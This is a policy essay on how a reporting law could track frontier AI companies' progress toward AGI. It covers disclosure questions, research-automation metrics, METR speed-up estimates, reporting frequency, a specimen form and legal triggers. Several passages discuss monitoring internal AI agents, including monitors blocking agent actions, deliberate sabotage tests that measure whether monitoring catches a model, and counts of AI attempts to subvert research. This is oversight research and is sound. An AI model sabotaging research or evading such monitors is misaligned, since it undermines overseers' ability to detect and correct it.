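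Anthropic's behaviour since then supports both sides. A company may well do more than it has promised, but competition limits how much it will do alone. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and in November it did slow down. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

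The rewrite that removed the pledge also added the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. Companies seem to find it easier to promise disclosure than restraint, presumably because disclosure helps rivals less. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a reporting law, but it also suggests that companies will protect details a rival could use. In July, Anthropic narrowed access to the unredacted reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to a group of at least 200.

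### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 meant to get several companies to act together. It calls for stronger internal controls, as well as outside audits and board oversight. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord also advocates steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

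Nobody can enforce the accord, because Congress did not pass it and it gives no agency the power to demand a document or impose a fine. Trump has called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's report of the signing. A company that made false public claims about complying might face a case under consumer-protection or securities law, but a company that openly withdrew would probably face only criticism. The auditors also report to the companies that hire them. The accord could still be useful to Congress, because after a year of outside audits the signatories will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical.

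### Whether voluntary rules adapt faster than law

The best argument for leaving this to the companies is that they can change their rules quickly. Readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework noticed that its phrase about compressing two years of progress into one could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. According to its version history, Anthropic fixed the definition within six weeks (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI made its new monitoring mandatory about a month after the Hugging Face breach. By comparison, California allowed a year just for advice on whether to change SB 53's definitions.

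But a company can weaken its rules as quickly as it improves them. In 2024 Anthropic found it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It disclosed this and extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, and a regulator might have agreed to the change, but Anthropic itself moved the deadline it had missed. OpenAI made a larger change in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, though The Decoder notes a condition that overall risk must not rise.

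Anthropic doesn't claim that voluntary rules are enough. Its current policy states that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is adequate. In his November essay, Amodei goes further and proposes legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reads these proposals as a minimum.

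A law could keep much of the flexibility by fixing the reporting date, the recipient and the penalties while letting the measures change. It would then need a rule for those changes. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research automation in April and again in July, between its first two Risk Reports, so the results in the two reports rest on different definitions. Congress could require a company that changes a measure to report the old and new versions side by side for a year.

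## Measures of progress a report could contain

No one can directly measure how far a company is from AGI, but a company can report indirect evidence: what its newest models can do, how much of its research they carry out, and how quickly the results are improving. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed lists of such evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI published some figures of their own.

### Fifteen questions about models in internal use

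California's quarterly summaries and the European code both cover internal use, but neither specifies what a company should disclose about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions to fill that gap. The questions would cover any model that does "privileged" work, meaning work that shapes the company's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. This includes models that the public can also use, so a company could not avoid the questions about its main research model by releasing it.

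| Category | What the company would answer |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do the internal models relate to the public ones? How do they score on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research? What share of internal inference (the computing that runs trained models) goes to them? Where do their abilities differ from those of public models? |
| Usage | What kinds of task do they do? Do they usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? |
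| Safety mitigations | What safeguards apply? How has the company tried to break them? How do the models score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor them? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? What rules and reporting channels do staff have? Which worrying behaviours does it watch for, and how would it respond? How does it review its practices? Who has access? |

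Officials would learn the most about progress from answers to the capability and usage questions. If a company's models typically ran without steering for a few minutes in January and for two days in October, that would be important to know even if the company never mentioned AGI.

Charnock and colleagues accept that 15 answers may be too many to start with, and they prioritise four: the behaviours a company watches for and how it plans to respond, the difference in capability between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that an expert reviews. They chose these because the benefit is large and the burden is small. For example, companies that signed the European code must already report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and OpenAI has publicly described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

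That is a sensible way to get companies to agree, but it favours safety over progress. Only the question about capabilities measures progress directly, and a company could answer it in a sentence because it only has to say how the models differ "broadly". Charnock and colleagues also considered asking about the time horizons of internal models' tasks, meaning how long those tasks would take a skilled person. They left this out as a lower priority, but a progress report should include it.

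### What rivals could learn from the answers

The capability questions raise most of the trade-secret concerns. If a company reports how it divides its computing power, or that its internal model belongs to a new family, a rival may learn about a large training run well before the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such details to regulators or auditors first and publishing them after a delay. A company could also publish a relative figure, such as "our internal use of models has tripled since January," which reveals less than the number of chips it uses.

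Companies have already published some information of this kind. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of later versions of Codex. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic disclosed benchmark results and a large increase in the model's hacking ability. Companies that volunteer this information will find it hard to argue that reporting it confidentially would ruin them.

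Charnock and colleagues also worry about racing, since a company that learned that a competitor had moved a large share of its computing into automated research might feel forced to do the same. They propose keeping such figures out of public documents and sending them to regulators, or to outside reviewers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. They think the remaining risk is minimal because disclosure also improves oversight. That argument is weak because better oversight of one company doesn't reduce the pressure on its rivals. Confidentiality is the better answer because rivals can't react to figures they never see, but it depends on the agency keeping those figures secure.

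Anthropic was willing to reveal its speed but not its methods when it redacted METR's November study. Charnock and colleagues, however, fear that news of a company's speed could set off a race.

Disclosure can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because it may have to publish what it finds. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential reports only partly solve this. The company still knows that a regulator might judge its practices inadequate.

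### Fourteen measures of research automation

Some of these questions build on *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes 14 metrics for how much AI research has been automated by AI and the effects of that automation. It considers how hard each metric would be to collect, how it could mislead, and how sensitive it would be.

Five of the metrics come from experiments. A company would test its models on research tasks, compare AI systems working alone against people and against mixed teams, and test for misaligned behaviour. It would also instruct a model to sabotage research and count how often the company's monitoring caught it. The fifth metric is compute efficiency, which doubles if reaching a fixed score takes half as much computing as it did a year ago. A company could report large efficiency gains even if its best achievable score had not improved.

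Two more measures come from asking staff about their own productivity and about AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run. Another three track daily work: how researchers spend their time, how many defects turn up in AI-generated work, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. The remaining four describe the organization: the number and performance of its researchers, how it divides its computing, how much it spends, and which actions AI systems are allowed to take without human approval.

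Chan and colleagues think governments should set up confidential reporting, and they name four promising candidates: AI's role in major decisions, subversion incidents, the division of computing, and the capital share of research spending. They would consider publishing industry-wide totals. With so few companies at the frontier, this would protect each of them only a little. If three companies reported their spending and the agency published the total, each could subtract its own figure to learn what the other two had spent combined.

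The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing, and it is the easiest of the four measures to calculate. If a company spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 75%. If it spends $18 billion and $2 billion the next year, the share rises to 90%. The share may have risen because AI systems are doing work the company would otherwise have hired people to do, or simply because the company paid for one enormous training run or chips became more expensive.

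How the company divides its computing helps to distinguish these explanations. Automation becomes the likelier one if the share used to run models for the company's own staff grew from 5% to 25%, but not if nearly all the growth in computing went into training. Chan and colleagues stress that their metrics work best when combined in this way.

The size of a company's research staff can be a misleading measure of how much research it has automated. Researchers become more valuable while AI makes each of them more productive, so a company may keep hiring almost until it no longer needs any of them, and layoffs would be a late sign of automation.

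Most of the metrics a report could contain measure automation that has already happened, and progress may not rise evenly with automation. Suppose AI does 19 of 20 equal parts of the research, and people still choose its direction. If the company can't move faster than those people decide, its measured automation will be 95%, but its pace may be fairly ordinary. Automating the last part would add only five points to the figure but could speed up all of the research.

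Another difficulty, raised in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), is that nobody has said what value of these metrics would be too high. Companies have published such numbers without proposing a level at which they would limit automation. This would be a serious defect in a law that set limits, but a reporting law can start without a limit, and a few years of comparable figures would make it easier to choose one.

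### The share of research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Its headline figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

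Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

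To get these percentages, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and had its own models rate the work. The method's main advantage over an experiment with hired participants is that it is cheap enough to repeat every quarter. Campbell (2026) notes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic wants other laboratories to be able to reproduce the method and third parties to validate it.

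But a rise from 1% to 26% could have more than one cause. If the model that rated August's work tended to give higher ratings than the one that rated February's, the share would have grown even if nobody worked differently. A company could test this by having one model rate both months. The records may also miss work that nobody wrote down, such as an hour a researcher spent thinking about which experiment to run. And because companies can use cheap agents to run many minor experiments that were not worth running before, AI's share of the work may rise faster than its share of the results.

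The oversight figures need just as much care. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

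A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses misbehavior. Chan and colleagues' sabotage experiment would help show which, because the company would know how many sabotage attempts were made. Reporting the blocking rate with the experiment's result would be far more informative than reporting either alone.

In its third measurement, Anthropic found that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research, and about 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. Mint says these figures came from a single week in July. A company could easily have an unusual week, or pick one, so a reporting law should require the average over the quarter.

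### Code and staff surveys

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026. This share is easy to measure but quite hard to interpret, because a thousand lines of routine tests add more to the total than a ten-line change that makes training twice as efficient.

The amount of code a company merges may be a more informative measure than the share written by AI. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't make researchers eight times as productive. Kwa (2026), of METR, estimates the effect on productivity by applying several standard economic models to Anthropic's figure, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In all of the models, coding agents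 alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

AI systems can write longer code than necessary, so the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about concise code. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, with which others at METR disagree, and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI increases their productivity. Anthropic's staff reported that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, an early version of the model it announced in April. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October the average in informal Slack polls was about 12 times for the best internal model, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort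 into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Estimates differ on how much productivity gains speed up AI progress. In April Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research estimates that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. On that estimate, a true 12-fold gain should have more than doubled the pace by October. Either the staff overestimated their gain or productivity speeds up progress less than Redwood thinks, and it isn't clear from the surveys which.

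Small surveys also have more ordinary faults. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, it found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. A progress report should at least give the exact question, how many people received it and how many replied.

### Whether research has become twice as fast

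A government would most like to know how much faster a company is moving overall. Anthropic's public answer in August was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report was less certain. The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

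Brinsa adds that METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up behind one of the company's leading indicators and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" was a more informative summary than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but the company had turned an uncertain number into a yes-or-no answer, and the number was almost exactly at the threshold. A report form can prevent this by asking for an estimate and a range.

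For a study published in November, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real work.

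The main evidence was an index that Anthropic adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

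METR was confident that the company had not simply begun to scale up its training computation faster. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called this share very uncertain. Measuring a speed-up is difficult, and dividing it among causes is harder, so a form should have separate questions for the size of a speed-up and its causes.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its claim in September to have built an automated "research intern". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's chief global affairs officer says that agents can perform some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but that AI systems are not yet independently producing better successors. He doesn't give a success rate or say how many tasks the agents attempted or how much help they needed. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether the agents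 complete one in ten such tasks on their own or nine in ten.

OpenAI seems to recognise that claims like this are hard to compare. Lehane wants governments to develop common ways to measure progress towards self-improving AI, and supports a mandatory federal framework that includes them. This position makes it harder for OpenAI to object in principle to a standard form.

### How one choice changes the answer

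Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the same data. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

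Which models a company counts also matters. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave the acceleration as 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. That argument fails once the internal models are included. A statutory report limited to released models could therefore miss the acceleration it was meant to detect.

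Time horizons are easier to picture than an index, but they depend heavily on the success rate used. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues wrote that the most advanced model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert programmer an hour and ten minutes. METR then found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. Comparing the two figures without accounting for the different success rates would make it seem that time horizons had grown almost 14-fold in a few weeks.

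A company that could choose its standard could produce such a leap to impress investors, or hide a real one from a regulator. Reporting both success rates every time would remove that temptation, but it would not help once models can complete the longest tasks in the test. Sixteen hours was already at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, and a government that relied on this measure alone would see progress appear to stop at that limit.

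### How often a company should report

Time horizons also roughly indicate how much an annual report would miss. If they double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* over *t* months. METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later data, estimates about three and a half months for recent models, and Anthropic has estimated about four.

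| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 3.5 months | 10.8 times | 3.3 times | 1.8 times |

If a model can handle 16-hour tasks when its developer files an annual report, and that length doubles every four months, the next annual report would describe a model that can handle 128-hour tasks, or more than three weeks of full-time work. With quarterly reporting, the next report would describe a model that can handle tasks of about 27 hours. The trend may well slow, and in one scenario in the commentary, doubling times return to seven months by the end of 2026. Even then, task horizons would more than triple between annual reports.

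Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, known to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. If the company had to report every January, the government would first learn of all three in January 2027, about six months after Model 2 was finished.

A single quarterly report is unlikely to reveal a change in the rate of progress. Over one quarter, a seven-month doubling time gives growth of 1.3 times and a four-month one gives 1.7, and the measurement error is large enough to hide the difference. An official would need several reports to be confident that the trend had changed, though these would arrive sooner with quarterly filing than with annual filing.

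Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company significantly changes how it uses its internal models. They prefer a separate document to a chapter in each system card, because a company may use a model for months of research that never leads to a particular release. A fixed date is also easier to enforce than a duty that begins when the company decides something important has happened.

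One proposal for quarterly reports on companies' internal use of AI does not fully define a significant change. One option is to require an update whenever a change undermines the company's previous argument that its internal use is safe. The length of each report could depend on how much has changed, so a quarter with nothing new might need only a page. But important changes could come so often that a company rushes its reports. The proposal does not estimate the staff time required, though most of it is expected to fall at the beginning, when a company has to inventory its models.

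Companies should send the agency their fastest-changing numbers every quarter. A longer annual report could still be useful for their forecasts and a full account of their methods.

### A specimen report form

The form below combines these proposals. Companies would cover unreleased models throughout, give a range with every estimate, and attach their definitions. The form follows Chan and colleagues' ratings of how sensitive each measure is, where available. Results that companies already like to advertise would mostly be public, while details of resources, plans and weaknesses would stay with the agency.

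The forecast is the least reliable entry in the form and the one companies would resist most. It is included because no other entry covers the future, and it is confidential partly because a public forecast would be easier to challenge as compelled speech.

| Field | Unit | What it would reveal | Risk of disclosure | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained or in training | Start and finish dates; number of operations | How far the best internal model is ahead of the public ones | High: shows rivals the company's plans | Confidential until release |
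| Benchmark results | Scores for the best internal and best released model, with test settings | The size of that lead in ability | Low for released models, higher for others | Public for released models |
| Time horizon | Hours of skilled-human time at 50% and at 80% success | How long a task the models can handle | Low for released models | Public for released models |
| Pace of improvement | Multiple of a fixed earlier period, with a 95% interval | Whether progress is speeding up | Moderate: rivals may speed up too | Estimate public, evidence confidential |
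| AI's share of research | Percentage of work at each level from AL0 to AL5, with the rating method | How far people have moved from doing the work to supervising it | Moderate | Public |
| Time without human steering | Typical and longest run, in hours | How independently the models work | Moderate: may attract criticism | Confidential, with a public summary |
| Division of computing | Quarterly average percentage for training, experiments, internal inference, customers and safety | Whether the company is shifting resources to automated research | High: shows strategy and may encourage racing | Confidential |
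| Capital share | Computing as a percentage of research spending | Whether computing is replacing labour | Moderate | Confidential |
| AI's role in major decisions | Number of decisions, by type and by degree of AI involvement | Whether people still set the direction | High: exposes internal decision-making | Confidential |
| Human review of training changes | Percentage that an expert reviewed, by method | How many errors could pass into the next model | Moderate to high: may expose weak oversight | Confidential |
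| Attempts to subvert research | Number and severity | Whether the models need closer supervision | Moderate to high: may expose weaknesses | Details confidential, total public |
| Staff survey | Exact question, number asked, number of replies, median and range | Where researchers find AI useful | Low | Public |
| Forecast | Probability of reaching each named capability within 6, 12 and 24 months | What the company expects to build next | High: shows rivals the company's plans | Confidential |

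## Deciding which companies are pursuing AGI

The specimen form cannot be used until a law identifies the companies that must fill it in, and "companies pursuing AGI" is too vague to identify them. Officials have to know where to send the form, and a company has to know before the deadline whether it must file a report. A court might well hesitate to fine a company for misreading a term that experts cannot agree on. Congress would therefore need to specify a trigger, a fact about a company or its models that makes reporting mandatory.

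The disagreement became very public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Business Today, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who objected that Huang had given no evidence or definition and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

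### Definitions in contracts and bills

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this definition requires a system both to be capable across many kinds of work and to do that work without a person directing every step. The charter does not explain how to count types of work or how to tell when a system has outperformed people at most of them.

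For several years, a lot of money depended on how AGI was defined. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the successive versions of this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024, The Information reported that under an unpublished agreement between the companies, AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for its early investors. Accountants could apply that test, but it has little to do with intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone can also generate billions of dollars.

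Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) stated that the revenue share between the companies would end upon verification, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would apply.

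The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. This was workable because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration under the contract. Under a reporting law, a declaration would bring paperwork and scrutiny, so a company would have reason to delay it. The same agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, but it limited the computing used for any models that Microsoft built towards AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property before a declaration. The two companies made this limit numerical because they might have to enforce it at any time.

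In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stopped relying on the term "AGI". OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause in their contract no longer applies. The panel that was meant to verify any declaration of AGI apparently never received one.

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill to create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. It defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems for specific tasks. The word "potential" would make this definition hard to use as a trigger for reporting, because an official could claim that almost any large model has that potential and the company could deny it.

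BillTrack50's *US S2604* (2025) records no action on the bill after its referral to committee. However, the bill's main idea, a steering committee on AGI, survived in the compromise version of the annual defence bill, described in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The final text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), became law that December. It gives the committee a vaguer name and several tasks concerning AGI, but does not define AGI. An advisory committee can manage without a definition because no penalties depend on it.

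The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. As of 30 June 2026, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public evidence that the Pentagon had set it up, though the law does not require an announcement.

Bills on superintelligence have not avoided the problem. In the U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, artificial superintelligence is AI that has, or could easily acquire through modification, three characteristics:

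- it can operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments;
- it can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks;
- it could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The middle item is nearly the same as Rounds's whole definition of AGI, so a system that merely matched people could qualify as superintelligent under this bill. But the bill's duties apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the definition affects only what the Energy Department must study and plan for.

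Much more would depend on the definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, as well as AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

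An Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News describes the same ban as applying to a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. The difference between matching and exceeding could determine whether a product is legal. "A broad range" is also a lower standard than "most", and a prosecutor could argue that existing models already meet it. Sanders and Casar announced their plan on 3 September, the day Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, a remark that could have been evidence against his company if the ban had been in force.

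### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Marcus, have tried to replace these phrases with a measurement. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. To test for this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human ability tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers had mostly argued about general intelligence without drawing on this literature.

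The method divides cognition into ten domains worth ten points each, and a total score of 100 would mean AGI. Each domain is made up of narrower abilities. Reasoning on new problems, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding other people's mental states, one for planning, and one for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 earned seven of these ten points, losing two on induction and one on adaptation.

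| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

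Readers would learn more from an annual report of this profile than from a company's claim to have entered an era. Using the total score as a legal trigger would be much harder. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on storing memories would get nine points for speed, although it is doubtful that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent.

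*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) raises a related concern, that the total is an arithmetic mean, and proposes a different measure. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, because each scored zero on storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total could mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile.

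Two careful graders may also reach different totals, because the method specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions so that evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* reported a score of 58 for GPT-5 from an early version of the paper, and the score was later revised by one point. A change that small is trivial in research, but it could decide whether a company had broken the law.

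*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves out autonomy and does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. A model could therefore score 100 and still not meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to be highly autonomous. The reverse problem is more serious for a government. A model could automate most of its developer's research and still lose ten points just because it could not hear.

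### Intent, computing and money

A reporting requirement based on stated intent would cover any company that says it is trying to build AGI. OpenAI would qualify because its charter states that goal. A rival with the same plans could avoid the requirement by calling its goal "advanced assistants", and a law like the Sanders-Casar ban would give it a strong reason to do so. Officials could look for intent in internal documents, but they would need the power to demand those documents before they knew whether the law applied.

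Even OpenAI's statements are ambiguous. Business Standard notes that its launch materials for Astra made no formal claim of AGI, so an agency would have to decide whether a company president's remarks to reporters count. Biden's 2023 order also covered companies that had shown an intent, but to develop a type of model that the order defined, with a provisional computing threshold. That kind of intent is easier to establish because a company planning a very large training run has to arrange for the chips. More efficient methods do not weaken a reporting requirement based on intent, but changes in terminology do. President Trump, for example, has already told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind.

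Training computation is the usual criterion because a company can calculate it in advance. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover the largest laboratories, whatever they call their goal, but it might also cover companies with no interest in AGI. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not require a model to be general-purpose, so it would cover a weather-forecasting system trained with that much computation. Companies could stay below the threshold by finding more efficient methods or by improving a model somebody else had trained.

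Gains in efficiency would quickly make a fixed compute threshold outdated. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10^26 operations in 2026 would need only about 4 × 10^24 in 2029.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would not let officials change its threshold on their own. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition that raised or lowered it, but the old figure would stay in place until Congress passed a joint resolution approving the change.

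A spending threshold for reporting comes closer to measuring ambition, since few companies spend billions of dollars on AI research without expecting remarkable results. The FRONTIER Act uses spending, together with revenue, to sort developers into size classes. But a test based on spending alone might require a company that had spent billions on self-driving cars to report on its progress towards AGI.

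A company could reduce its reported spending by dividing the work among partners or charging its researchers' salaries to an ordinary product. If an investor supplied computing instead of cash, officials would have to work out what it was worth. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls as methods improve, so a fixed dollar threshold would miss more and more companies that could do what today's leaders do. The leaders would probably remain covered because they tend to put their savings into larger models.

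### A benchmark as the trigger

A capability trigger would depend on what a company's models can do rather than on these indirect measures. It would apply to an efficient newcomer as readily as to a large laboratory. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the trigger would give the government no warning of a training run. Companies usually want high test scores, but the trigger might lead a company near the legal threshold to prefer a low score or not run the test.

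The launch of Astra shows how widely the scores one could choose for a single model can differ. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, places a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The model runs inside a harness, which is software that controls, among other things, what the model remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

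ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. If a law set its threshold at a score of 80%, the same OpenAI model could bring the company under the law or leave it exempt, depending on which harness was used.

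Specifying the harness would not be enough, because the score also depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum reasoning setting, 38.6% at medium and 17.5% at low. If the threshold were 50%, a company could stay below it by submitting the medium result. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

Both harnesses have a reasonable purpose. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare companies on equal terms. OpenAI had complained about it in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With the standard harness, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after each move and eventually lost access to its oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarized the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.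 OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but it was right that people use its products with these settings on.

The best result is more useful for a legal trigger, because a government needs to know what a company can do with everything it has. The law could count the highest score achieved with any setup the company uses or sells, and require the company to file the settings. It would also have to address scores achieved with software built by others. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If that result crossed a legal threshold, it would be unclear whether Anthropic or Nvidia should file the report.

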